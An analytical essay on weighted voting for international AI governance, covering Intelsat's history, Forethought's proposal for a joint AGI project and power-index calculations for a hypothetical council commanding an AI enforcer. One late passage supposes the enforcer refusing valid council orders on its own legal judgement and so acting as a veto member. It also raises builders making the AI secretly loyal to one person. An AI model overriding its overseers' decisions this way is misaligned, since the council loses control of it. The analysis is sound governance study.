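The companies that build AI systems currently write the rules for them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would instead let governments settle the most important of these rules, voting in proportion to their shares in a joint project. The plan is based on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat used weighted voting from 1964, when one member was far ahead of the others in a new technology, as the United States is now in AI.

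### Intelsat's first voting rules

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025), the US chose an international project mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. But it negotiated with a small group of mostly European allies, because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

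Each member's votes depended on how much it would use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave nineteen members the following shares of both the votes and the costs.

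| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other European members together | 5.7 |

(Hadshar puts the American share at 60.1%, but the shares in the treaty add up to 100 only with 61.0.)

Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they could not agree, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could decide those alone. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined share to 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%, which was still a majority.

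Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed more support. The members in favour had to have at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, which meant 73.5 votes in 1964. The eighteen members other than the United States had only 39 votes, so the United States could block any of these decisions, but it needed help to pass one. Britain and France together had enough votes to provide that help, but France and West Germany, with 12.2, did not.

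The United States would usually have found the extra 12.5 votes it needed. If the other members had voted by coin toss, it would have succeeded about 84% of the time, by a bell-curve estimate. The main danger was a European bloc. The fifteen European members had 30.5 votes, and if they all refused, Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5.

The treaty dealt with this danger too. For some decisions about the first satellites, the extra support required fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could overcome a European refusal if all three supported it. The United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Britain, with 8.4 votes, could not have provided enough support alone.

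The United States, the largest voter, also had influence beyond its votes. Its member on the committee was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat also managed the satellite system, so it drafted the annual budgets and recommended which satellites to build. However, Hadshar reports that most decisions were unanimous.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. *Article IX*, a copy of the new voting rules from Japan's space agency (JAXA), shows that votes were still weighted by use, but no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of them. If a member's share was larger, the other governors divided the excess equally.

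A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. On a board of about twenty, blocking a decision therefore took at least four governors with more than a third of the votes. The United States could no longer block one alone, even with 40% of the votes.

A separate assembly voted on amendments to the treaty. Pelton explains in *INTELSAT*, an insider's account from the mid-1980s, that every country had one vote there. A large share of the votes on the board therefore gave a country no extra votes on amendments.

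The United States could have blocked the new treaty that ended its control of Intelsat. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that the treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the existing members, together holding at least two-thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half the shares, and the old rules would have stayed in force until new ones replaced them. According to Hadshar, it gave up control because it cared most about a few early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and traded later influence for speed and control at the start.

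This precedent is encouraging but limited, because a member that loses control of a council may still be powerful enough to act outside it. In 1984 the American president authorised rival satellite systems, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors. Pelton writes that more than seventy countries had sent letters and diplomatic notes expressing concern about such a step.

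### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought proposes a joint project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission. The plan has nine founding countries. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

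Votes would be based on equity. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of this 10% would be split equally among those countries and half according to population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would have votes.

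Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the fundamental parts of the "model spec", which sets out the goals and rules the AI should follow.

The proposal gives the United States a majority because the author doubts that the country would accept less. The United States already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that it controls completely. A majority would also let it make everyday decisions quickly. Forethought expects that giving the other members a say over major decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project.

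The author calls the proposal tentative, expects many of its details to be wrong, and does not plan to develop it further. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population. The author has also become more doubtful about having any international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

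### Ordinary decisions

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. The other members could not pass one even if they all voted together, because they would have only 48%. The United States therefore has Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices of 100%, and every other member has indices of zero.

The United States' own procedures therefore matter more than the project's. At Intelsat, according to GAO, the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission decided together how Comsat should vote. If a president could instruct the American delegate without consulting anyone, that president alone would control every ordinary decision.

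The line between ordinary and major decisions is therefore crucial, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix has no procedure for settling disputes about it. All decisions not listed as major need only a simple majority, so the United States could arguably settle such disputes itself. Under Intelsat's 1973 rules, the board's chairman decided a comparable question, whether a matter was substantive or only procedural. Two-thirds of the governors present could overrule him, with each governor having one vote.

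### Major decisions

The United States would have a veto over major decisions, because these need two-thirds of the vote and the other members hold only 48%. Any four of the nine founders could also block a major decision, because six must agree. The four founders from the chip supply chain could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Even if the Five Eyes countries all agreed, they would still need one more founder.

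If other countries' votes always meet the two-thirds requirement once the United States and five other founders agree, the outcome depends only on the founders' condition and the American veto. The table shows the founders' power in this case, calculated from all 512 possible coalitions of the nine founders.

| Measure | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding the outcome | 36.3% | 13.7% |
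| Banzhaf index | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 44.4% | 6.9% |
| Power to prevent a decision | 100% | 37.6% |
| Power to initiate a decision | 22.2% | 8.4% |

The two indices differ because, as in the council of five, the Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to nearly unanimous coalitions.

By these figures, the United States would be much more constrained than it was under Intelsat's first rules. If the other eight founders voted by coin toss, at least five would support an American proposal 36% of the time, compared with about 84% for the equivalent decisions at Intelsat in 1964. Still, 93 of the 512 coalitions (18.2%) could pass a major decision, compared with 2.6% in the present UN Security Council. The Security Council's low figure is consistent with Forethought's concern that a UN-led project could end in stalemate in the Council.

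Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to get better terms. Once the project existed, a voting alliance of the eight would add little. If they all agreed to vote yes whenever at least five were in favour, major decisions would pass in the same cases as before.

The table's assumption may also be too generous to the United States. All nine founders together have 67% of the votes, only a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the United States and five of them would have about 61.4%. They would need another 5.3 points from countries that had bought equity or received some of the reserved 10%. Without that support, all nine founders would have to agree.

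Forethought wants the model spec to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the members did not agree to this constraint at the start, the United States could later veto it. If they did agree to it, the United States could not remove it without the support of five other founders, at least under the voting rule in the main proposal.

### Two gaps in the draft treaty

The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but, unlike the main proposal, does not also require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would need only another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, from any countries. Countries that bought the 23% could supply them even if all eight other founders and every country with reserved equity were opposed. The omission is probably an oversight in a rough draft, since the proposal describes the requirements for major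 decisions as meaningful constraints on American power.

The other gap is that the draft makes votes proportional to equity but doesn't say whether to recalculate the shares when some equity has no votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, voting countries would have only 77% of the equity. If the members then recalculated the shares, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would have the same share at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold equity did not count.

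The table compares the possible rules for major decisions. A point is one percent of all equity.

| Founders' condition | Who holds the 23% | What the United States needs | Who else could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Countries | Five founders, and 14.7 points in all | Any four founders, or holders of more than 33.3 points |
| No | Countries | 14.7 points | Holders of more than 33.3 points |
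| No | Companies, shares not recalculated | 14.7 of the other 25 points | Holders of more than 10.3 points |
| No | Companies, shares recalculated | Nothing | Nobody |
| Yes | Companies, shares recalculated | Five founders | Any four founders |

In the fourth case, the United States is a dictator on every decision. The draft lists treaty amendments as major decisions, so the United States could also rewrite the treaty alone, including the list of major decisions. In the last case, the indices are exactly those calculated above, because the United States meets the vote requirement by itself and only the founders' condition still limits it.

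Companies would not have to buy all 23 points, because the United States reaches two-thirds of the votes once 22 points of equity have no votes. It is unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for other countries in good standing, and the proposal restricts the board to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the reserved equity had no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12 points.

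Intelsat's 1964 treaty set the threshold at 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, so the United States would have needed allies however large its share became. A fixed fraction such as two-thirds does not guarantee this when the total number of votes can change.

Forethought's treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first one was. Permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft does not set out how members would adopt them. If they counted as an amendment, the United States could block them, so the other members would depend on its willingness to give up control as it did in the 1970s. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but Hadshar points out that the United States may be less willing to give up control if its dominance in AI grows.

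### Keys, switches and chips

Forethought proposes restraining the United States through encryption as well as votes. The AI's weights would be encrypted and the key divided equally among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The United States would have no veto, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it, but any four founders could together block the unlocking.

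The founders would also divide the data centres between them, with half the computing capacity in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The switches are meant as protection in case the United States seized the data centres, but if each country could use them alone, one with 2% of the votes could stop the AI to obstruct a decision that everyone else supported. The author thinks the United States might refuse such an arrangement, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

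The draft treaty includes neither the divided key nor the switches, but some founders would have leverage without them. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip manufacturers cannot currently replace, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them whatever its share of the votes. Hadshar notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, but this could change if it developed its own industry or acquired enough chips. The Netherlands would then have only its votes and any technical controls the founders had built.

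## Which communities could command the AI enforcer, and which could block it?

The council's five communities start with only their votes, since they have no encryption keys to divide and no chip machines to withhold. Communities A, B, C, D and E have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes, which match their percentages of the population. An instruction to the enforcer needs 51 votes, and an amendment to its rules needs 67. A coalition can command the enforcer if it has enough votes to pass a proposal, and it can block a proposal if the other communities don't have enough votes to pass it.

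*Representation-Compatible Power Indices* points out that the minimal winning coalitions define a voting rule completely, so they also determine who can block. A coalition can block if it includes at least one member of every coalition that can command. For amendments, the minimal coalitions that can command are ABC, ABD, ABE and ACD. A belongs to all four and can block alone. B belongs to all except ACD, so B can block with C or D. C, D and E can also block together, since each of the four coalitions includes at least one of them.

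The table covers both kinds of decision and three other rules the founders might consider: one vote per community with a simple majority, square-root votes with the 73.6% threshold from the Jagiellonian formula, and a double majority of three communities with 65% of the votes. It lists only minimal coalitions, and all the results come from counting the 32 possible coalitions.

| Rule | Can command | Can block | Smallest population that can command | Smallest population that can block |
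|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 51 votes | AB, AC, ADE, BCD | AB, AC, AD, BCD, BCE | 55% | 50% |
| Amendments, 67 votes | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD | A, BC, BD, CDE | 70% | 35% |
| Equal votes, majority | Any three | Any three | 35% | 35% |
| Square-root votes, 73.6% | ABC, ABDE, ACDE | A, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE | 75% | 25% |
| Double majority | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE | A, BC, BDE, CDE | 65% | 35% |

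Every coalition that can stop an instruction can also pass one, except AD and BCE, which have 50 votes each and can only stop each other. *The topology of simple games* (2025) uses "blocking" only for coalitions like these, which lose but whose opponents also lose. The five communities can divide into two camps in 16 ways, counting the one in which they all agree. In one of these divisions, neither camp can pass an instruction, and in seven, neither can pass an amendment.

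B and D together can stop an amendment that every other community wants, as A can, because they have 35% of the population between them.

With equal votes, C, D and E can command the enforcer against the wishes of A and B, who have 65% of the population. Square-root votes with a 73.6% threshold make this kind of minority command impossible, but they let C and E, with a quarter of the population, block everything. The double majority differs from the amendment rule only in that A, C and E, with exactly 65% of the votes, can also command the enforcer, so B and D can no longer block it. A and B also have 65%, but they are only two communities, so C, D and E can block them.

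(These percentages count everyone in each community. If a bare majority of citizens decides each community's vote, about half as many people are enough, as with the nested votes inside a bloc.)

The lists are exact, but they describe a single vote under fixed rules. Control of an enforcer also depends on things a power index leaves out: what an instruction can achieve, what happens when a proposal fails, how the winners can affect later votes, and whether the enforcer obeys only the council.

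### When an instruction does the work of an amendment

Suppose the rules forbid tolls on shared roads. Repealing the ban takes 67 votes, so A can block it. But B, C and D could use their 55 votes to instruct the enforcer to ignore tolls until further notice. The ban would remain in the rules, but nobody would enforce it, and A's veto over repeal could not prevent this. Fifteen coalitions could pass such an instruction, compared with nine that could repeal the ban. Whenever an instruction can achieve what an amendment would, the lower threshold determines which coalitions can do it.

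Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, a mathematical study of whether voting rules survive votes to replace them, argues that a higher threshold for changing a constitution can become a "dead letter". This can happen because, unless the founders are careful, ordinary votes cover budgets, appointments and emergencies. For an AI enforcer, the budget might include patrols and computing power, and the appointments might include the engineers who maintain it. A majority too small to repeal the ban on invasions could still leave the enforcer unable to stop an invasion.

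A lower voting threshold can undo a higher one, as happened in California. Until 2000, local school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a statewide ballot proposition could change that requirement with only half. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe how Proposition 39 reduced the requirement to 55%. It passed with 53.4%, which would have been too little to pass a bond under either the old threshold or the new one. They call such an arrangement "inherently unstable".

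A majority can also reinterpret a rule without amending it. Barberà and Jackson note that the US Senate needs 67 of 100 votes to change its own rules. But in November 2013, 52 senators voted to reinterpret the rule that required 60 votes to end debate on most nominations, so that a simple majority was enough. If the council of five decided by ordinary vote whether a proposal was an instruction or an amendment, 51 votes would be enough to pass almost anything.

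Forethought's plan for an international AI project closes part of this gap. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include enforcing the project's agreements and judging whether a country outside the project is in good standing. The United States would have a majority of the votes but could not excuse a violation alone. It might still be able to cut the budget for detecting violations, since budgets are not listed as major decisions.

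### What happens if the council cannot agree

A failed vote changes nothing, so its effect depends on the enforcer's existing mandate. If the mandate continues until the council changes it, blocking a vote preserves the present rules, and A can keep any rule that suits it. The United States has similarly held up the IMF's quota increase by withholding its consent.

If the mandate expires every year unless the council renews it, a blocking coalition can end it by refusing to renew. If renewal needed 51 votes, A and D together could shut down the enforcer. If it needed 67, A could do so alone, and B and D could do so together. The coalitions and power indices are the same whether or not the mandate expires, but a refusal ends an expiring mandate and keeps a permanent one in place.

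Both kinds of block exist in the European Union. Hungary held up the EU's twentieth package of sanctions against Russia, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Eurocommissaris*, a Dutch news report. The earlier sanctions stayed in force. But EU governments have also had to renew their economic sanctions against Russia every six months by unanimous vote, and one government's refusal would have ended them.

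An expiring mandate favours the community that would do best without an enforcer. If A had the strongest army, it could threaten to let the ban on invasions lapse and demand new rules in return for renewing it. E could hardly make the same threat, because it would be among the first to be invaded. A's power to block renewal would then be close to a power to command. This is conjecture, because it depends on military strength and willingness to take risks, which vote counts don't measure.

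The founders would therefore need to write down what happens if a deadline passes without agreement. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but does not settle whether the temporary ones continue if the members miss it.

### How one victory can decide later votes

Power indices treat each vote separately, but a winning coalition might change the weights, the threshold or the membership and so gain an advantage in the next vote.

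Gafni calls a voting rule *self-maintaining* if no vote held under it would replace it. In the model, each voter prefers the rule that would most often give it the result it wants. When everyone votes by coin toss, each voter therefore prefers the rule that gives it the largest absolute Banzhaf measure.

Suppose the council could change its voting rules by an instruction. B, C and D, with 55 votes, could pass a new rule under which any two of them decide everything. B and C would get their way 75% of the time instead of 66%, and D 75% instead of 59%. A would become a dummy. As we have seen, these three also gain by forming an alliance, but an alliance lasts only while its members keep their promises. If the arrangement were part of the council's rules, they would no longer need to trust each other.

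The new rule would also be hard to remove. Gafni proves that a weighted voting rule is safe from replacement, whatever voters expect of future decisions, only if none of its minimal winning coalitions has more than two members. The proof assumes that voters share the same expectations and keep the existing rule when a change would make no difference to them. The council's rule for instructions fails this test because ADE and BCD are minimal winning coalitions with three members each. A rule that lets any two of B, C and D decide would pass.

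The higher threshold for amendments gives the council some protection. When A and B agree on an instruction, they always get their way, because they have 65 of the 100 votes. When they disagree, exactly one of them gets its way, so any new rule that made A win more often would make B win less often. The same is true of A and C, who have 60 votes together. Every coalition with the 67 votes to amend the rules includes A and either B or C, so no new rule for instructions could make all its members win more often. This holds whatever disputes the communities expect, provided they all expect the same ones.

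The protection depends on how the votes are divided as well as on the two-thirds threshold. Barberà and Jackson give an example with 16 voters who have one vote each and decide ordinary questions by simple majority. Five of them almost always want to keep things as they are, and the other eleven almost always want change. The eleven make up more than two-thirds of the voters and already know which side they will usually be on, so a two-thirds threshold would not stop them from voting to let any six members pass a proposal.

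A very high threshold can be unstable for a different reason. Under square-root votes at 73.6%, the council can be divided into three groups (A alone, B with D, and C with E) so that no two of them have enough votes to pass anything. If two groups supported most proposals and the third opposed them, with the groups taking turns as the opponent, each group would lose two-thirds of the time. If any two groups were enough to pass a proposal, each would win two-thirds of the time. By one of Gafni's results, all five communities could then prefer a lower threshold, and even requiring unanimity to change the threshold would not preserve the old one.

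### How A, D and E could take over the council

A coalition could also use the enforcer against its opponents. Suppose the enforcer checks the delegates' credentials and collects their votes, and the rules do not forbid an instruction that suspends a community's vote. A, D and E accuse B of hiding weapons. By 55 votes to 45, the council instructs the enforcer to reject B's votes until inspectors have searched every depot.

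With B suspended, 75 votes remain. A, D and E have 55 of them, or 73%, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the rules. Before the suspension, they were 12 votes short.

A gains far more than its partners. It now has 40 of the 75 votes and can pass any instruction alone. If it uses this power to suspend C as well, it will have 40 of the remaining 55 votes and can also amend the rules alone. The table shows each stage, with thresholds recalculated from the votes that still count.

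| | All five vote | B suspended | B and C suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 100 | 75 | 55 |
| Votes needed for an instruction | 51 | 38 | 28 |
| Votes needed for an amendment | 67 | 50 | 37 |
| Can pass an instruction | AB, AC, ADE, BCD | A | A |
| Can pass an amendment | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD | AC, AD | A |

A therefore needs the support of D and E only once. After the first vote it can instruct the enforcer without them, and after the second it can rewrite the enforcer's rules alone, although it still has only 40% of the population.

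The numbers in this sequence follow from the voting rules, but it is less certain that D and E would agree to take part. They would lose all influence over instructions once B was gone, and a vote held right after to guarantee their position would fail if A changed its mind. Gafni also models voters who look ahead and reject a tempting change because of what would follow. In his calculations for four and five voters, some rules survive only because voters are this cautious.

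D could also do better by joining B and C to suspend A instead. That would leave 60 votes, with 31 needed for an instruction. D's chance of deciding an instruction would double from 18.8% to 37.5%, and E's would double to 12.5% even though it took no part. To win D over, A would have to offer money or protection worth more than this, or frighten D into agreeing. But delegates who were angry with B might not weigh these gains.

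B, C and D could get around A's veto in the same way. Once A was suspended, they would have 55 of the 60 remaining votes and could amend the rules however they liked. If an instruction can suspend a vote, no community's position is safe, because every coalition that can pass an instruction can then pass an amendment.

### Which rules would have stopped them?

If a suspension had counted as an amendment, A, D and E would have failed at the first vote, because they had 55 votes and would have needed 67. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* set a similar barrier, requiring 70% of the total voting power to suspend a member's voting rights. The IMF must first declare that the member has failed in its obligations and can no longer use the Fund's general resources, and the member must then persist in its failure for a reasonable period.

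With this rule, A, D and E would again have failed, and they would also have had to wait. But A, C and D have exactly 70 votes and could still have suspended B. The other four communities could not suspend A, because together they have only 60 votes. A high threshold for suspension therefore protects the largest community best, even if it is the one that breaks the rules.

The European Union can suspend a member state's vote only if all the other member states agree. Under that rule, C alone could have prevented B's suspension. *Asul din mâneca lui Orbán*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, describes how some politicians wanted to suspend Hungary's vote under Viktor Orbán, but the support of the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, was enough to make that impossible.

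According to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026), the EU has started this procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and has never reached the stage of suspending a vote. It closed the Polish case in 2024 after a new government took office, and the European Parliament is now preparing to end the Hungarian one for a similar reason. The EU's rule would have prevented the takeover by A, D and E, but it can also protect a member that most others believe has broken the rules, as long as one other member supports it.

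Another safeguard would be to keep the thresholds at 51 and 67 votes however many members were suspended. A, D and E could still have suspended B, but their 55 votes would not have been enough for an amendment, and A could not have passed instructions alone. But A would have gained a veto over instructions, because C, D and E have only 35 votes between them. This rule would have stopped the takeover after its first step, but it would not have undone the harm to B.

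Any of these rules would have to cover every way of stopping a community from voting. Otherwise, A, D and E could instruct the enforcer to detain B's delegate, or to close the road to the council chamber on the day of a vote, without formally suspending B.

### Whose orders does the enforcer follow?

All these counts assume that the enforcer obeys only valid council decisions. An engineer who could give it secret orders would be a dictator, but every index would put the engineer's power at zero because the engineer has no votes. The same is true of anyone who could falsify the vote count that reaches the enforcer.

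Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and a company could make it loyal to one country or person. The members could vote to forbid this, but they would also need a way to check that the company had complied.

The enforcer could also refuse some orders itself, for example by declining to suspend B because it considered the instruction unlawful. An enforcer that can refuse any instruction is in effect a sixth member of the council with a veto. If it accepted or refused valid instructions by coin toss, it would decide the outcome in 15 of 32 cases and A would in 11, giving them Banzhaf indices of 37.5% and 27.5%. Each community's chance of deciding an instruction would fall by half. A coin toss is a crude model of an AI's legal judgement. An enforcer that refused only a few extreme orders would have much less power, though its discretion would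 be greatest in the disputes where control mattered most.

An enforcer might have to decide which council to obey. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, amendments needed the consent of all thirteen states. As Gafni notes, the states soon replaced the Articles with a constitution that needed the approval of only nine. Any state could block an amendment, but it could not stop the others from starting again under new rules. Similarly, if A vetoed an amendment, B, C, D and E could set up a second council and pass it there. A would still have its veto in the old council, so the enforcer would have two sets of instructions.

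## Can weights and thresholds be set to make capture harder?

The founders could try to prevent some of these takeovers by choosing different votes and thresholds. So far we have calculated each community's power from the votes. The founders would have to work backwards, deciding how much power each community should have and then looking for votes and a threshold that produce it. Researchers call this the *inverse problem*.

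### From power back to votes

If the founders want each community's Banzhaf index to equal its share of the population, the targets are 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Under the present rule for instructions, the indices are 44%, 20%, 20%, 12% and 4%. The absolute differences add up to 12 percentage points.

Leech solved this problem for the IMF by repeated correction. His method starts with a guess at the votes and calculates every member's index. It then gives more votes to members whose index is below its target and takes votes from members whose index is above it:

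new votes = old votes + λ × (target index − actual index)

The number λ (lambda) sets the size of each correction. The method then repeats the calculation with the new votes. If the votes stop changing, the corrections must be zero, so every index equals its target.

For the IMF's 178 members in 1999, the method matched power to the targets almost perfectly. Leech's target for the United States was 17.55% of the power, the same as its share of the votes. With a 50% threshold, it needed only 14.06% of the votes to reach that target. With an 85% threshold it needed 69.78%, because other large members come so close to having vetoes that they must lose most of their votes before the American power index can rise. The United States would then have a veto and could pass any proposal with about half of the remaining votes. Few people would call this council balanced, even though every member's index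 would be on target.

The method fails in the council of five. If λ is 1, the first correction changes the votes to 36, 30, 20, 8 and 6. The indices become 36%, 28%, 28%, 4% and 4%, and their total difference from the target rises from 12 points to 22. The second correction changes the votes to 40, 27, 12, 14 and 7, which makes E a dummy and raises the total difference to 33 points.

Smaller corrections would not solve the problem, because a council of five has only 117 possible weighted voting rules. Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, list 25 for four members, 1,111 for six and nearly a billion for nine. In a large council, moving a few votes changes the result for only a tiny fraction of the coalitions, so the power indices change smoothly. With five members, the indices jump when a coalition starts to win or lose and otherwise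 stay the same.

Only 62 of the 117 rules for five members prevent two opposing coalitions from both winning, and none of the 62 comes closer than 10 points to the target. The table compares the present rule with three alternatives.

| Rule for instructions | A | B | C | D | E | Total difference | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% | – | – |
| [51; 40, 25, 20, 10, 5] | 44% | 20% | 20% | 12% | 4% | 12 points | 47% |
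| [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1] | 36% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 4% | 10 points | 41% |
| [7; 4, 3, 2, 1, 1] | 41.7% | 25% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 10 points | 38% |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] | 38.5% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 11.5 points | 50% |

When a council has too many possible rules to check each one, Kurz and Napel write the problem as a set of linear inequalities. A computer then checks whether any rule lies within, for example, 8 points of the target. If one does, it tries 4 points, and if not, a larger number, until it finds the best rule. Leech's method doesn't guarantee the best rule, because it can stop at votes that no small change would improve, even if a very different rule would be better.

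Adding members does not make every target distribution of power possible. Alon and Edelman prove in *The inverse Banzhaf problem* that if two members have almost all the power and neither is close to being a dictator, their power must be almost equal. So no council, however large, can come close to giving one member 75% of the power, another 25% and everyone else none.

They also show that a council can meet almost any target if each region sends enough representatives. The five communities could send 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 delegates with one vote each, which would match their target shares exactly. But this works only if the delegates vote independently. If each community's delegates always voted together, the rule would be [11; 8, 5, 4, 2, 1], which has the same winning coalitions as the present rule for instructions.

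### Raising the threshold

Matching power to population does not by itself prevent a takeover. Most safeguards against a takeover also make useful decisions harder to pass, and Coleman's power to act gives a common measure of this difficulty. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold while keeping the council's present votes.

| Threshold | Power to act | Communities with a veto | Dummies |
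|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | 47% | None | None |
| 56–60 | 41% | None | None |
| 61–65 | 34% | A | None |
| 66–70 | 28% | A | None |
| 71–75 | 22% | A | None |
| 76–80 | 16% | A, B | None |
| 81–85 | 13% | A, B, C | D, E |
| 86–90 | 9% | A, B, C | None |
| 91–95 | 6% | A, B, C, D | E |
| 96–100 | 3% | All | None |

The narrowest majorities that can command the enforcer are ADE and BCD, with 55 votes each. A threshold of 60 stops both and gives nobody a veto, because B, C, D and E together have 60 votes without A. But A and C together also have 60 votes, so they can still command the enforcer. A threshold of 61 would stop them, but it would leave the four communities other than A one vote short and so give A a veto. In any council with 100 votes, a threshold that stops every coalition of 60 gives a veto to any member with 40.

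Raising the threshold reduces the power to act much more in a large council. Leech calculated that the IMF's power to act fell from 50% at a simple majority to 22% at a threshold of 60%, and to 3% at 70%. Between thresholds of 50% and 60%, the United States' power to prevent a decision rose from 76% to 98%, while its power to initiate one fell from 76% to 28%. Most of the protection therefore came from the first ten points.

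### Double majorities, caps and separate thresholds

The founders could instead require support from a minimum number of communities, or cap the votes any one community can cast. The table compares these options with the present rules. The cap of 30 affects only A, which loses ten votes. This leaves 90 votes in total, so an instruction needs 46 and an amendment needs 60.

| Rule | Minimal winning coalitions | Power to act | Veto |
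|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 51 votes | AB, AC, ADE, BCD | 47% | None |
| 51 votes and three communities | A with any two others, BCD | 41% | None |
| 60 votes and three communities | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, BCDE | 34% | None |
| Instructions with a cap of 30 | AB, AC, BCD, BCE | 47% | None |
| Amendments, 67 votes | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD | 28% | A |
| Amendments with a cap of 30 | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, BCDE | 31% | None |

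Requiring the consent of at least three communities prevents A from commanding the enforcer with a single partner. It would not have stopped A, D and E from suspending B, because they are three communities with 55 votes between them. Also raising the threshold to 60 votes would have stopped them, but A could then block any instruction with any one other community, even E.

The cap removes A's veto over amendments without preventing any amendment that could pass before. It is the only safeguard in the table that increases the power to act. The disadvantage for A is that it has 40% of the population but only a third of the votes. D also loses voting power, although the cap isn't aimed at it. For instructions, A, D and E now have only 45 of the 90 votes, and D's chance of deciding the outcome falls from 18.8% to 6.3%. Intelsat's later rules shared a capped member's excess votes among the others,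 which would change these results again.

Separate thresholds let the council require a large majority only where that protection is most useful. If every decision needed 67 votes, opening a road would be as hard as rewriting the rules. Leech gives reasons for both high and low thresholds, since a high threshold can protect minorities from arbitrary decisions, but a council needs to be able to act easily when events are urgent.

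Separate thresholds fail if an instruction can have the same effect as an amendment, as it did in the takeover by A, D and E. The founders could prevent this by requiring 67 votes whenever the communities disagree about which kind of decision a proposal is, but A could then delay an urgent inspection just by claiming that the inspection changed the rules.

### Splitting a community in two

A could get around the cap by splitting into two communities with 20 votes each. Neither would reach the limit, so they would again have 40 of the 100 votes between them. If they always voted together, they could block every amendment, as A could before the cap. A rule that requires a minimum number of communities has a similar weakness, because the two halves would count as two communities.

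Without a cap, the effect of splitting depends on whether the halves still vote together. The table shows the results for instructions if the halves vote independently, based on a count of all 64 coalitions of six communities.

| Community | Banzhaf index before | Banzhaf index after | Chance of a swing before | Chance of a swing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or its two halves | 44% | 36.7% together | 68.8% | 34.4% each |
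| B | 20% | 25% | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| C | 20% | 18.3% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| D | 12% | 15% | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| E | 4% | 5% | 6.3% | 9.4% |

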